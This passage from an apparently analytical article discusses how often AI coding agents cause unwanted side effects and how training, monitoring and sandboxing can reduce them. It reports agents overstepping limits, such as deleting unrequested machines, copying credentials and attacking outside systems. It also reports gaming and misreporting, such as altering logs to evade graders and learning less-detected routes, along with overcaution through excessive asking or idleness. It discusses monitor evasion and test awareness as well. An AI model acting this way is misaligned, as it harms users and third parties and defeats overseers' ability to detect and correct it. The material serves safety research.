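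The simulation did little better than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average error was no lower. Of the 11 rates that changed, it was closer on 8, and a developer would most like to know about these changes in advance.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which removed differences in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error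 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers also wanted to rule out kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. A single odd response is easy to overlook, so they assumed only that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. If one sighting had been enough, the threshold for a single kind would have been nearly seven times lower.

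Rates also drift while a model is in use. They typically varied more within one deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation. Forecasts based on the most recent conversations are therefore probably better than forecasts based on a longer period.

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Estimates from WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. That is good enough for a rough estimate of chat behaviour, but there is no such check yet for agents.

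### Simulating the tools

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chat model because its next response may include hundreds of tool calls, and rebuilding everything those calls could reach is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues have a second language model make up the tool results. Its guesses improve when it has more information about the original situation. It receives the original run, so if a command is repeated exactly, it can return the same result, including any network failure. It can also run commands in a container holding the code as it was at the time, look up the results of similar calls, and read, but not change, some network services.

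Another model tested the simulator's realism by comparing a real continuation with a simulated one and picking which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all four kinds of help. The test used roughly 120,000 runs from OpenAI's own employees.

A convincing transcript is a weak basis for counting side effects like the stray web server. The server would be counted only if the container or the simulator reproduced it and the monitor detected it. Nothing would prompt the simulator to include an effect that never shows up in a tool result, such as an oversized cache on the host. Replaying a single turn also can't show how a note in the agent's memory affects a later session.

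### Severity-3 actions in OpenAI's coding work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies this method to the company's internal coding work. A monitor gives each simulated run a severity from 0 to 4. The monitor relies heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading private code to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

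In one example from monitoring real internal use, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them under the names it had been given, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected. A rule about which kinds of action the agent may take would have allowed this, because the user had asked for deletion, but an authorization set naming the three requested machines would have excluded it.

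OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, but gives the rates only in a chart. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reads the longest bar as 0.00251, or about one task in 400. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi interprets that bar as the rate for a single category, circumventing restrictions. If so, the total for all categories would be at least as high.

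OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives exact counts for a later comparison. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 73 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol at severity 3 (0.135%) and 34 runs of GPT-6 Astra (0.063%). Neither model received a severity-4 flag. The difference is too large to be chance, although with only 34 flagged runs, the 95% range for Astra's rate is about 0.04% to 0.09%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials were more common for Astra.

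Sol's rate in this comparison is about half the 0.25% from July, even if the July figure covers only one category. The tasks were different, and OpenAI had expanded the categories it tracks from 6 to 11. A severity-3 rate is therefore useful for comparing two models on the same set of tasks, but it isn't a fixed property of either model.

Errors by the monitor matter a great deal at rates this low. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of real cases that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of acceptable runs that it flags by mistake, the share of runs with a flag is

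$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, and the monitor catches 80% of real cases ($s$) and wrongly flags one in 5,000 acceptable runs ($f$). It then flags about 0.06% of all runs ($q$), and a third of those flags are false alarms. A developer can estimate $f$ by having people check the flagged runs. Estimating $s$ is harder because someone has to find the missed cases among tens of thousands of unflagged runs.

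A change in $s$ could also make a new model look safer than it is. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severity-3 actions but only 37% of Astra's, OpenAI would have found roughly the same counts even if both models took such actions at the same rate. OpenAI did find that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. But such a large drop in $s$ would be surprising, because OpenAI's production monitor also has access to the model's actions, and highly destructive actions are often recognizable without the reasoning.

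OpenAI describes the absolute rates for both models as low. thezvi disagrees about Sol, arguing that one serious overstep in 400 tasks is a lot when people are supervising agents less and less. Even at Astra's lower rate, a programmer who gives it 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, on work like OpenAI's could expect about three severity-3 actions a year, compared with nearly seven from Sol.

### How the test changes the rate

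OpenAI tested the same two models in several other ways. The results below have different definitions of failure as well as different tasks, and the last two rows are for the highest reasoning effort:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed internal coding tasks | A flag at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Ambiguous office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | Any of seven bad outcomes, such as an unauthorized purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
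| Ambiguous office tasks without those rules | The same | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Work interrupted by a warning or a refusal of access | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard security exercises with a forbidden shortcut nearby | A substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

Sol's failure rate ranges from about one in 740 to nearly two in three, depending on the test. Astra's improvement over Sol also varies. Failures fell by about half on replayed work and to zero in the security exercises, which OpenAI designed after its own models had broken into outside systems during similar exercises. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to target these exercises, though its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. It also cautions that zero attacks on two planted targets is limited evidence about other situations.

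A single detail in the instructions can affect how often an unwanted effect occurs as much as the choice of model does. In simulated security exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained who would be harmed by inaccurate data. By the $3/n$ rule, zero cases in 20,000 runs puts the rate for that prompt below about 0.015%.

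Rates from tests built around temptations, such as SABENCH's 15.2%, can contribute to an estimate for ordinary work if the tester also knows how often the tempting situation arises. Divide the work into types, let $w_h$ be the share of ordinary tasks that belong to type $h$, and let $p_h$ be the failure rate within that type. Then

$$p = \sum_h w_h\,p_h$$

Suppose 1% of a company's tasks involve deleting files, and the agent deletes the wrong ones in 5% of those. Wrong deletions then occur in 0.05% of all tasks, so a random sample of 2,000 tasks would contain one on average. A sample of 1,000 deletion tasks and 1,000 others would contain 50 on average, which gives a far better estimate of $p_h$, the failure rate, for deletions.

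The estimate is weakest for the other 99% of the work. A thousand runs there without a failure still allow a failure rate of 0.3%, six times what the deletions contribute. Sampling more of the risky tasks improves the estimate for dangers the tester already knows about, but leaves fewer runs for finding others. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for very rare failures, but warn that old conversations may not contain the situations in which a new model would fail.

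### Searching through past runs

Developers can also look for unwanted effects in past runs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model might have had internet access.

That search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed this in August, while collecting material for an outside investigation, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing set. The first search's results could not have revealed the gap, because a transcript that was never collected adds no incident to the results, just like a transcript with nothing wrong in it.

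Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, so finding them again is only modest evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

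All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so it did.

| Model | What led to the incident | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated the real internet as a simulation despite clear evidence against this | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database |
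| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had the same name | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Decided that it was on a replica of the internet | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Was unable to abort its task | Broke into other organizations' systems |

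The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, which makes seven in total. A useful rate would divide seven by the number of hard security exercises with accidental internet access, which Anthropic hasn't given and which is certainly far smaller than 481 million. Dividing by all 481 million runs gives about one in 69 million, but most of those runs had no opportunity to do anything similar.

Anthropic estimated the conditional rate in another way, by re-running the models from points in the original transcripts. The research model stopped its attack in the real incident but continued in most of the re-runs, so the original transcript alone made it look more careful than it was. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

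Anthropic also built a simulated exercise like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates apply to a rare and badly configured situation, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its pre-release tests had not detected the behaviour because they never included a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

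The searches can also miss incidents if the reviewer is misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning, and they caught every incident in the test except the one with Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

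### When the model recognizes a test

Estimates from tests assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as it would in use. To check how easily a model can tell the two apart, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, and labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

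In replayed conversations, this and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The advantage was smaller when OpenAI replayed coding work with Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The original runs came from several models, so part of the gap may be due to Astra's habits rather than the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on the test of realism, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

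It's possible to put a rough limit on how much the awareness in these runs could matter. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model knows it is in a test, and suppose that it behaves perfectly in all of them. If those tasks are otherwise no more tempting than the rest, the rate without awareness would be

$$p_{\text{unaware}} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}}}{1-a}$$

With $a$ at 9.6%, Astra's severity-3 rate would rise only from 0.063% to 0.069%. In a similar check, OpenAI left out every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

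Awareness that a model doesn't write down is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how common it is. If Astra recognized half of the replayed tasks as tests without writing so, and behaved well for that reason, its underlying rate would be about 0.125%, close to the rate measured for Sol. In Apollo Research's red-team tests, which did not use replayed coding work, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

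Transformer reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw Sol break rules and exploit loopholes more than any other public model it had evaluated, but was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol did so. Astra's lower rates could mean that it oversteps less often or only that it does so less openly. Counting more flags in the same kind of test can't show which is true.

Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may be less careful. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate might therefore overestimate how often they would take such actions on real systems.

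The original Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to discount such results entirely, since that model also wrongly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reported in July that the models had apparently believed these statements, but later withdrew that claim. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

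## Training on effects as well as results

A developer who has measured how often an agent causes an unwanted effect may want to train the agent to stop causing it. For the date library, the effect could be upgrading packages for the whole machine. The upgrade raised the chance of a passing patch from 80% to 84%, so rewarding passing patches trains the agent to upgrade. The developer could lower the reward for every run with an upgrade, but only if the training software detects the upgrade.

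### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the software detects an upgrade with probability $q$ and then subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward. Runs with the upgrade earn $0.84 - q\lambda$ on average, and runs without it earn 0.80. The reward gap is now

$$\Delta = 0.04 - q\lambda$$

and training discourages the upgrade only if $\lambda$ is greater than $0.04/q$.

| Share of upgrades detected | Penalty needed |
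|---|---|
| 100% | More than 0.04 |
| 10% | More than 0.4 |
| 1% | More than 4 |
| 0% | No penalty works |

False alarms raise the required penalty. If the software also flags a share $f$ of the runs without an upgrade, the penalty has to exceed $0.04/(q-f)$. No penalty is large enough if the software flags both kinds of run equally often.

Another option is the product $r(y)\cdot c(e)$, which is zero when a violation is detected. Upgrading then earns $0.84(1-q)$, which is less than 0.80 once the software detects about 4.8% of upgrades. But the product takes nothing from a run that would have failed anyway. Suppose a task has no permitted solution, and a forbidden shortcut works half the time. The shortcut earns $0.5(1-q)$ and honest work earns nothing, so training favours the shortcut unless detection is perfect. A subtracted penalty can still work if it exceeds $0.5/q$, which is 12.5 times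 the minimum for the package upgrade. A developer therefore has to set the penalty high enough for the tasks where breaking the rule helps most, some of which may have been made impossible by mistake.

These thresholds assume that the trainer does not rescale rewards. Many methods divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Pu and colleagues calculate that a single success among $n$ runs gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$. By the same arithmetic, if eight runs all pass and one receives a penalty, that run's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 0.04 or 4. The size matters only in groups where some runs fail.

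A large penalty can also interfere with learning the task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), an early test environment for side effects, compares agents trained on reward alone, which often acted unsafely, with agents that also received a simple penalty for changing things from their starting state. The penalty rose slowly to its full size during training, presumably to give the agents time to learn something useful before it discouraged them from acting.

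### Setting a limit instead

Choosing $\lambda$ in advance requires knowing that the upgrade is worth 0.04, and this value may change as the model improves. With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable rate and lets the training program find the penalty. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected task reward, $C(\theta)$ the rate of detected upgrades and $d$ the highest acceptable rate. The problem is then

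$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le d$$

A standard way to solve it is to train on

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - d\big)$$

and to adjust the penalty after every batch of runs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\theta) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the limit is 1% and the software detects every upgrade. While more than 1% of runs include an upgrade, $\lambda$ rises. Once it passes 0.04, the penalty for upgrading exceeds the gain, and the upgrade rate starts to fall. When the rate drops below 1%, $\lambda$ falls too. The multiplier may overshoot several times, but it hovers around 0.04 without anybody having to work out that figure.

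A constraint doesn't solve the detection problem, because the limit applies only to upgrades the software detects. If it detects one in ten, a 1% limit allows the agent to upgrade in 10% of its runs. If it detects one in a hundred, the agent can upgrade in every run without exceeding the limit, and $\lambda$ never rises.

Under the strictest limit, zero, every detection raises $\lambda$ and nothing lowers it, so even occasional false alarms keep the penalty growing throughout training. The agent may learn to avoid whatever triggers them, including useful work. It is also safer to set a separate limit for each type of effect, because a single limit on the total would count a deleted folder and a stray web server equally.

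### OpenAI's training on conflicting edits

OpenAI has used effects as a training signal for its coding agent, Codex. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the run. An agent that finds unexpected changes in a file may try to restore the earlier version, and a harmless instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that delete the user's work.

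OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. A second model made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent received a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI doesn't say how large this reward is or how it combines with the reward for the task.

A general penalty for changing things could have made this problem worse. If the penalty is measured from the project's starting state, undoing the user's edits reduces it. Krakovna and colleagues had found the same incentive in their grid worlds, where agents interfered with other people's actions to keep things as they were. OpenAI's reward avoids this incentive because it depends on who made the change.

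To check the result of this training, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for later models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card report scores for the newer models.

| Model | Score (1 is best) | Change that OpenAI describes |
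|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Training with conflicting edits |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | The same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | The same training, plus instructions to clarify conflicts with the user |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when tested again) | Training to undo only the agent's own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | No extra cautious instructions in the prompt |

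The scores rose a good deal, but we can't tell from the table how much of the rise came from the training. The score had already risen by 0.04 between the two models before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it rose another 0.05 with that model. The largest increase, 0.12, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added instructions to the prompt. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same model with and without the training.

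A second test suggests that the lesson was fairly narrow. Here the agent has to undo its own work after a long run, in a workspace that also contains changes by a simulated user:

| Model | Original test | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

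GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the original test but worse on this one. A general habit of protecting the user's work should have moved both scores in the same direction, even though the second test is harder and scores on it are expected to be lower. GPT-5.5 did much better at undoing its own work after OpenAI trained specifically for this situation.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train the models to be more autonomous and to preserve the user's edits without the extra cautious instructions. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure, which counts only runs that finish the task correctly without overwriting anything. Roughly half of the runs that protected the user's work therefore still failed the task. An agent can score well on avoidance alone by being careful or by doing very little.

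### Why GPT-5.6 overstepped more often

Despite this training, Sol took more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5. The conflicting-edit training covers only one kind of overstep. In one case, a user had asked Sol to keep the work running, but a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. Training an agent to leave edited files alone doesn't obviously teach it anything about credentials.

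OpenAI suspects that persistence was part of the cause. At the highest reasoning efforts, which are common in the company's internal work, Sol keeps trying for longer than GPT-5.5, and system prompts that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. This fits the calculation for impossible tasks, since a persistent agent runs out of permitted options with time left to try the forbidden shortcut, which an agent that gives up early rarely reaches.

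Better detection may also explain some of the increase. OpenAI tested whether a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning could recognize destructive actions. It did much better with Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol's reasoning describes planned deletions more openly. The monitor that assigns severity levels also relies on the reasoning, so it may have caught actions by Sol that it would have missed in GPT-5.5. But the two models were about equally easy to monitor on average across all of OpenAI's tests of this kind, so better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

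OpenAI's tests of whether a model asks before risky actions gave little warning. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the score went from 1.00 to 0.98 for financial transactions and from 0.98 to 0.99 for important messages, while the general score went from 0.94 to 0.93. The tests cover cases where a policy tells the model to ask, but the user with the failing cloud job had given no instructions about credentials.

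### Changes to reinforcement learning after July 2026

OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests in July 2026. OpenAI then reviewed their training and found that the training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, the agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, which the provided interface didn't allow. It obtained administrator access, changed the time and was again rewarded.

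Both are cases of a positive $\Delta$ in real training. The rate of this kind of probing rose during one of the runs that produced the main model in the incident. OpenAI had not meant to include impossible tasks, but says that faults are hard to avoid in training runs of this size. It also says that most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's history. Users often want a model to find shortcuts, so it is hard to draw the line between a useful shortcut and cheating.

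OpenAI lists seven changes to reinforcement learning for its most capable models. Several involve reward models, which score an agent's behaviour during training. The right-hand column is an interpretation of how each change relates to the penalty calculation, since OpenAI doesn't describe the changes in these terms.

| Change | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Use reward models that penalize unsafe behaviour throughout training | Add a penalty where there was none |
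| Make these reward models more sensitive and consistent, and cover more situations | Raise $q$ and lower $f$ |
| Train models to be honest about their actions and failures | Raise $q$, if the training software uses the agent's reports |
| Reduce the exploitation of weak graders, tools and oversight | Remove some of the reward for breaking rules |
| Add training data on actions that harm outsiders | Cover more kinds of effect |
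| Train and test agents that interact, so that they resist messages from unverified channels | Cover effects that one agent causes through another |
| Set severity thresholds for intervening in a training run | Let people enforce a limit |

The last change resembles a constraint, except that people respond by containing the problem or by correcting it, either during training or before the next run. Stopping to do this takes time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident and did not restart a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

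For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning" as one of several improvements. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions, changed the data used before reinforcement learning, and gave the model many worked examples of how its principles apply, including what common sense looks like for an agent.

Astra oversteps much less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. In ambiguous office tasks without a policy on when to ask, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% for Sol to 6.8% for Astra, and destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. OpenAI also tested what a model does after a second model blocks one of its commands as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI built that test after Astra had finished training, so Astra's result can't come from training on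 the test.

These results are good evidence that the combination worked, but they don't show which part did, because OpenAI changed the data, the grading and the model at the same time. It also hasn't published the size of any penalty. Instructions may matter as much as training. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their rate under the simple prompts it uses for research models. Removing cautious instructions from GPT-5.6 may plausibly have contributed to its oversteps, though OpenAI hasn't tested this.

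### Teaching a model what its tools do

An agent can learn from a penalty only after it breaks the rule. Demonstrations avoid this by showing the agent the right behaviour, as the ROME team did with its safety data. Kovalenko and Redchych generated such demonstrations automatically, using their labels for what each tool does. Their program created office tasks with correct solutions and checked each solution against their rules on confirming, repeating and reading first.

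They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 6,000 of these runs mixed with 15,000 public examples of tool use. A task counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal, changed nothing unrelated and followed the rules.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the kinds used in training | 53% | 99% |
| Harder office tasks, including unfamiliar kinds | 52% | 81% |
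| An online shop whose tools never appeared in training | 74% | 83% |

The shop result hides a serious failure to ask before acting. In 547 shop tasks, the original model took 7 irrevocable actions without confirmation and the trained model took 24. On familiar office tasks, training had almost eliminated such actions, which the original model took 94 times in 498 tasks. Success at buying an item in the shop fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the version of the training, mostly because the agents paid without asking. They also tended to change an order's delivery address without reading the order first.

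The likely reason is that the model never saw the labels. It saw each tool's name, description and parameters, so it could learn to ask before using the calendar's delete function without learning to ask before anything irrevocable. To test this, Kovalenko and Redchych put the labels into the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the demonstrations. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, and the share of purchases with prior confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. But the number of violations per task didn't fall significantly and stayed higher than the untrained model's.

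The same pattern appeared in the three other small models. Before training, they took 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed actions in the shop, and afterwards 45, 6 and 39. Some had used the shop's tools very little before training, so they had fewer chances to do harm. All four models have at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models may generalize better. But OpenAI's two tests of protecting the user's work gave a similar result on much larger models, so a rule learned with one set of tools may not carry over to another.

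Kovalenko and Redchych also tried training against bad actions. They took a point in a run where the correct next step was known, paired that step with a mistake, and trained the model to make the mistake less likely. Three versions of this method were no better overall than continuing to train on good examples. One reduced unconfirmed actions in the shop from 24 to 5, but success fell by 16.6 points. Another taught the model not to complete office tasks one at a time when a single call would do, but its success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30% because it had learned to avoid actions that looked like the mistake. These methods used stored examples, so they don't show how a penalty would work when the agent learns from its own runs.

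### The case for rewarding outcomes alone

Some researchers think that extra training signals do more harm than good. Pu and colleagues argue that developers add them to compensate for two faults in ordinary outcome-based training. The first fault is that groups are too small. The probability that a group contains both successes and failures, without which it produces no update, is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

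where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of runs. For a task with a 5% success rate, only 34% of groups of eight contain both, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Researchers who used small groups found hard tasks unhelpful and turned to rewards for partial progress. Pu and colleagues object that such a reward can favour runs that make progress in the wrong direction.

The second fault is that the model drifts when training repeats the same tasks many times. The paper's remedy includes using each run for only one update and adding a small KL penalty, which keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the original model. With these changes and a reward only for passing every test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 86.9% of AppWorld's standard test tasks and 67.6% of its harder ones. This was more than 50 points above the untrained model and the best score on the public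 leaderboard in February 2026. The same principles raised a smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 points.

This is strong evidence that outcome-only training can teach a small model long tasks. It is much weaker evidence about side effects, which the paper didn't measure separately. AppWorld's tests already reject many unrequested changes, so training on its outcomes includes part of the frame condition, while SWE-bench's tests cover only the code. Li and Shi's outcome-trained agents provide more direct evidence. They learned their tasks but broke procedural rules in nearly every episode, which suggests that outcome-only training doesn't prevent side effects.

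The KL penalty does help with one kind of side effect. In the two-route example, if the choice of route were the model's only choice, a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ would bring the upgrade rate $p$ to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's rate. If an effect makes no difference to the reward, $\Delta$ is zero and its rate returns to $p_0$ instead of wandering at random. The package upgrade is different. Starting from 1%, a reward gap of 0.04 raises its rate to 2.7% if $\beta$ is 0.04 and to 36% if $\beta$ is 0.01. The KL penalty slows the spread of a profitable side effect, but a weak one doesn't stop it, and it does nothing about bad habits that the original model already had.

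Pu and colleagues have a good argument against crude penalties, and the shopping cart is a case where such a penalty went wrong. The strongest version of outcome-only training would probably keep their pass-or-fail reward and have the verifier check more of the final state. It would still miss effects that leave no trace in that state, such as data sent elsewhere.

### Asking too often and doing too little

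An agent can avoid nearly every unauthorized effect by asking about everything. Suppose an action is forbidden with probability $h$, a forbidden action costs $\lambda$, and a question costs $k$. The agent earns more by asking whenever

$$h > \frac{k}{\lambda}$$

If there is no penalty for asking questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever a violation is possible. With a violation penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ and a question penalty of $k = 0.02$, asking raises it only if the chance of a violation is above 5%. So a training set that penalizes violations also needs tasks in which asking is a mistake.

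Kovalenko and Redchych's harder office test includes such a case, in which the user asks the agent to cancel a meeting and adds that there is no need to ask. The original model completed 32% of these tasks, and the trained versions completed at least 96%. OpenAI tests whether a monitor can recognize when agents avoid work by asking for permission even though the request is already clear, but it doesn't report how often this occurs.

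Agents can also learn to do less in general. In one variant of the tool-label training, a tenth of the office tasks lacked the necessary tool, so the only correct response was to decline. Afterwards, Qwen3-4B did better on the harder office tasks, but in the shop it made fewer tool calls, succeeded less often and took 42 unconfirmed actions, up from 24. Falcon3-3B almost stopped using the shop's tools, with its calls falling from 6.20 per task to 0.01. It had no safety violations, but its success rate halved, so the training would look successful only if violations were the sole measure.

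### Learning to avoid detection

Training can also make an agent better at avoiding the detector without making it better at avoiding the effect. Suppose the date-library agent has two ways to upgrade the machine's packages. The software always detects the first but detects the second only one time in ten, and the penalty is 0.1:

| Route | Passing patches | Average reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
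| No upgrade | 80% | 0.80 |
| Upgrade that the software always detects | 84% | 0.74 |
| Upgrade that it detects one time in ten | 84% | 0.83 |

Training moves the agent to the third route, so the measured rate of upgrades may fall by 90% while the true rate stays the same. As with penalties for length, behaviour shifts towards whatever is penalised less. A penalty above 0.4 would fix this example, but choosing that value requires knowing about the third route.

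OpenAI found that some agents that had cheated tried to delete or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automatic grader wouldn't notice. None of the observed attempts to falsify a record of tool use changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read, which is a good reason to keep those logs out of the agent's reach. The agents wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning, which made it useful evidence.

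That evidence could disappear if training penalized incriminating thoughts, because the model could then raise its reward by not writing them down. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the reasoning. Astra still got better at controlling what it writes there as reinforcement learning went on, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may be necessary to preserve it as evidence, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

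One precaution is to measure effects differently after training than during it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) used a simple penalty during training and a more computationally intensive measure of side effects for the final scores. Another precaution is to leave some effects out of the penalty and check whether training changes them too. For the date library, a developer could penalize machine-wide upgrades, leave the documentation server out of the reward, and count both before and after training. If upgrades become rare but the server is still running as often as before, the agent has learned to avoid machine-wide upgrades but little about leaving a machine as it found it.

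## Limiting and undoing effects during a run

Suppose training has reduced how often the date-library agent upgrades packages across the whole machine to one run in a hundred. That run can still break the maintainer's other projects, and a grader that reads only the patch will pass it. If the operating system blocks every write outside the project folder, the upgrade always fails, without anyone having to detect it.

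### Network and workspace limits

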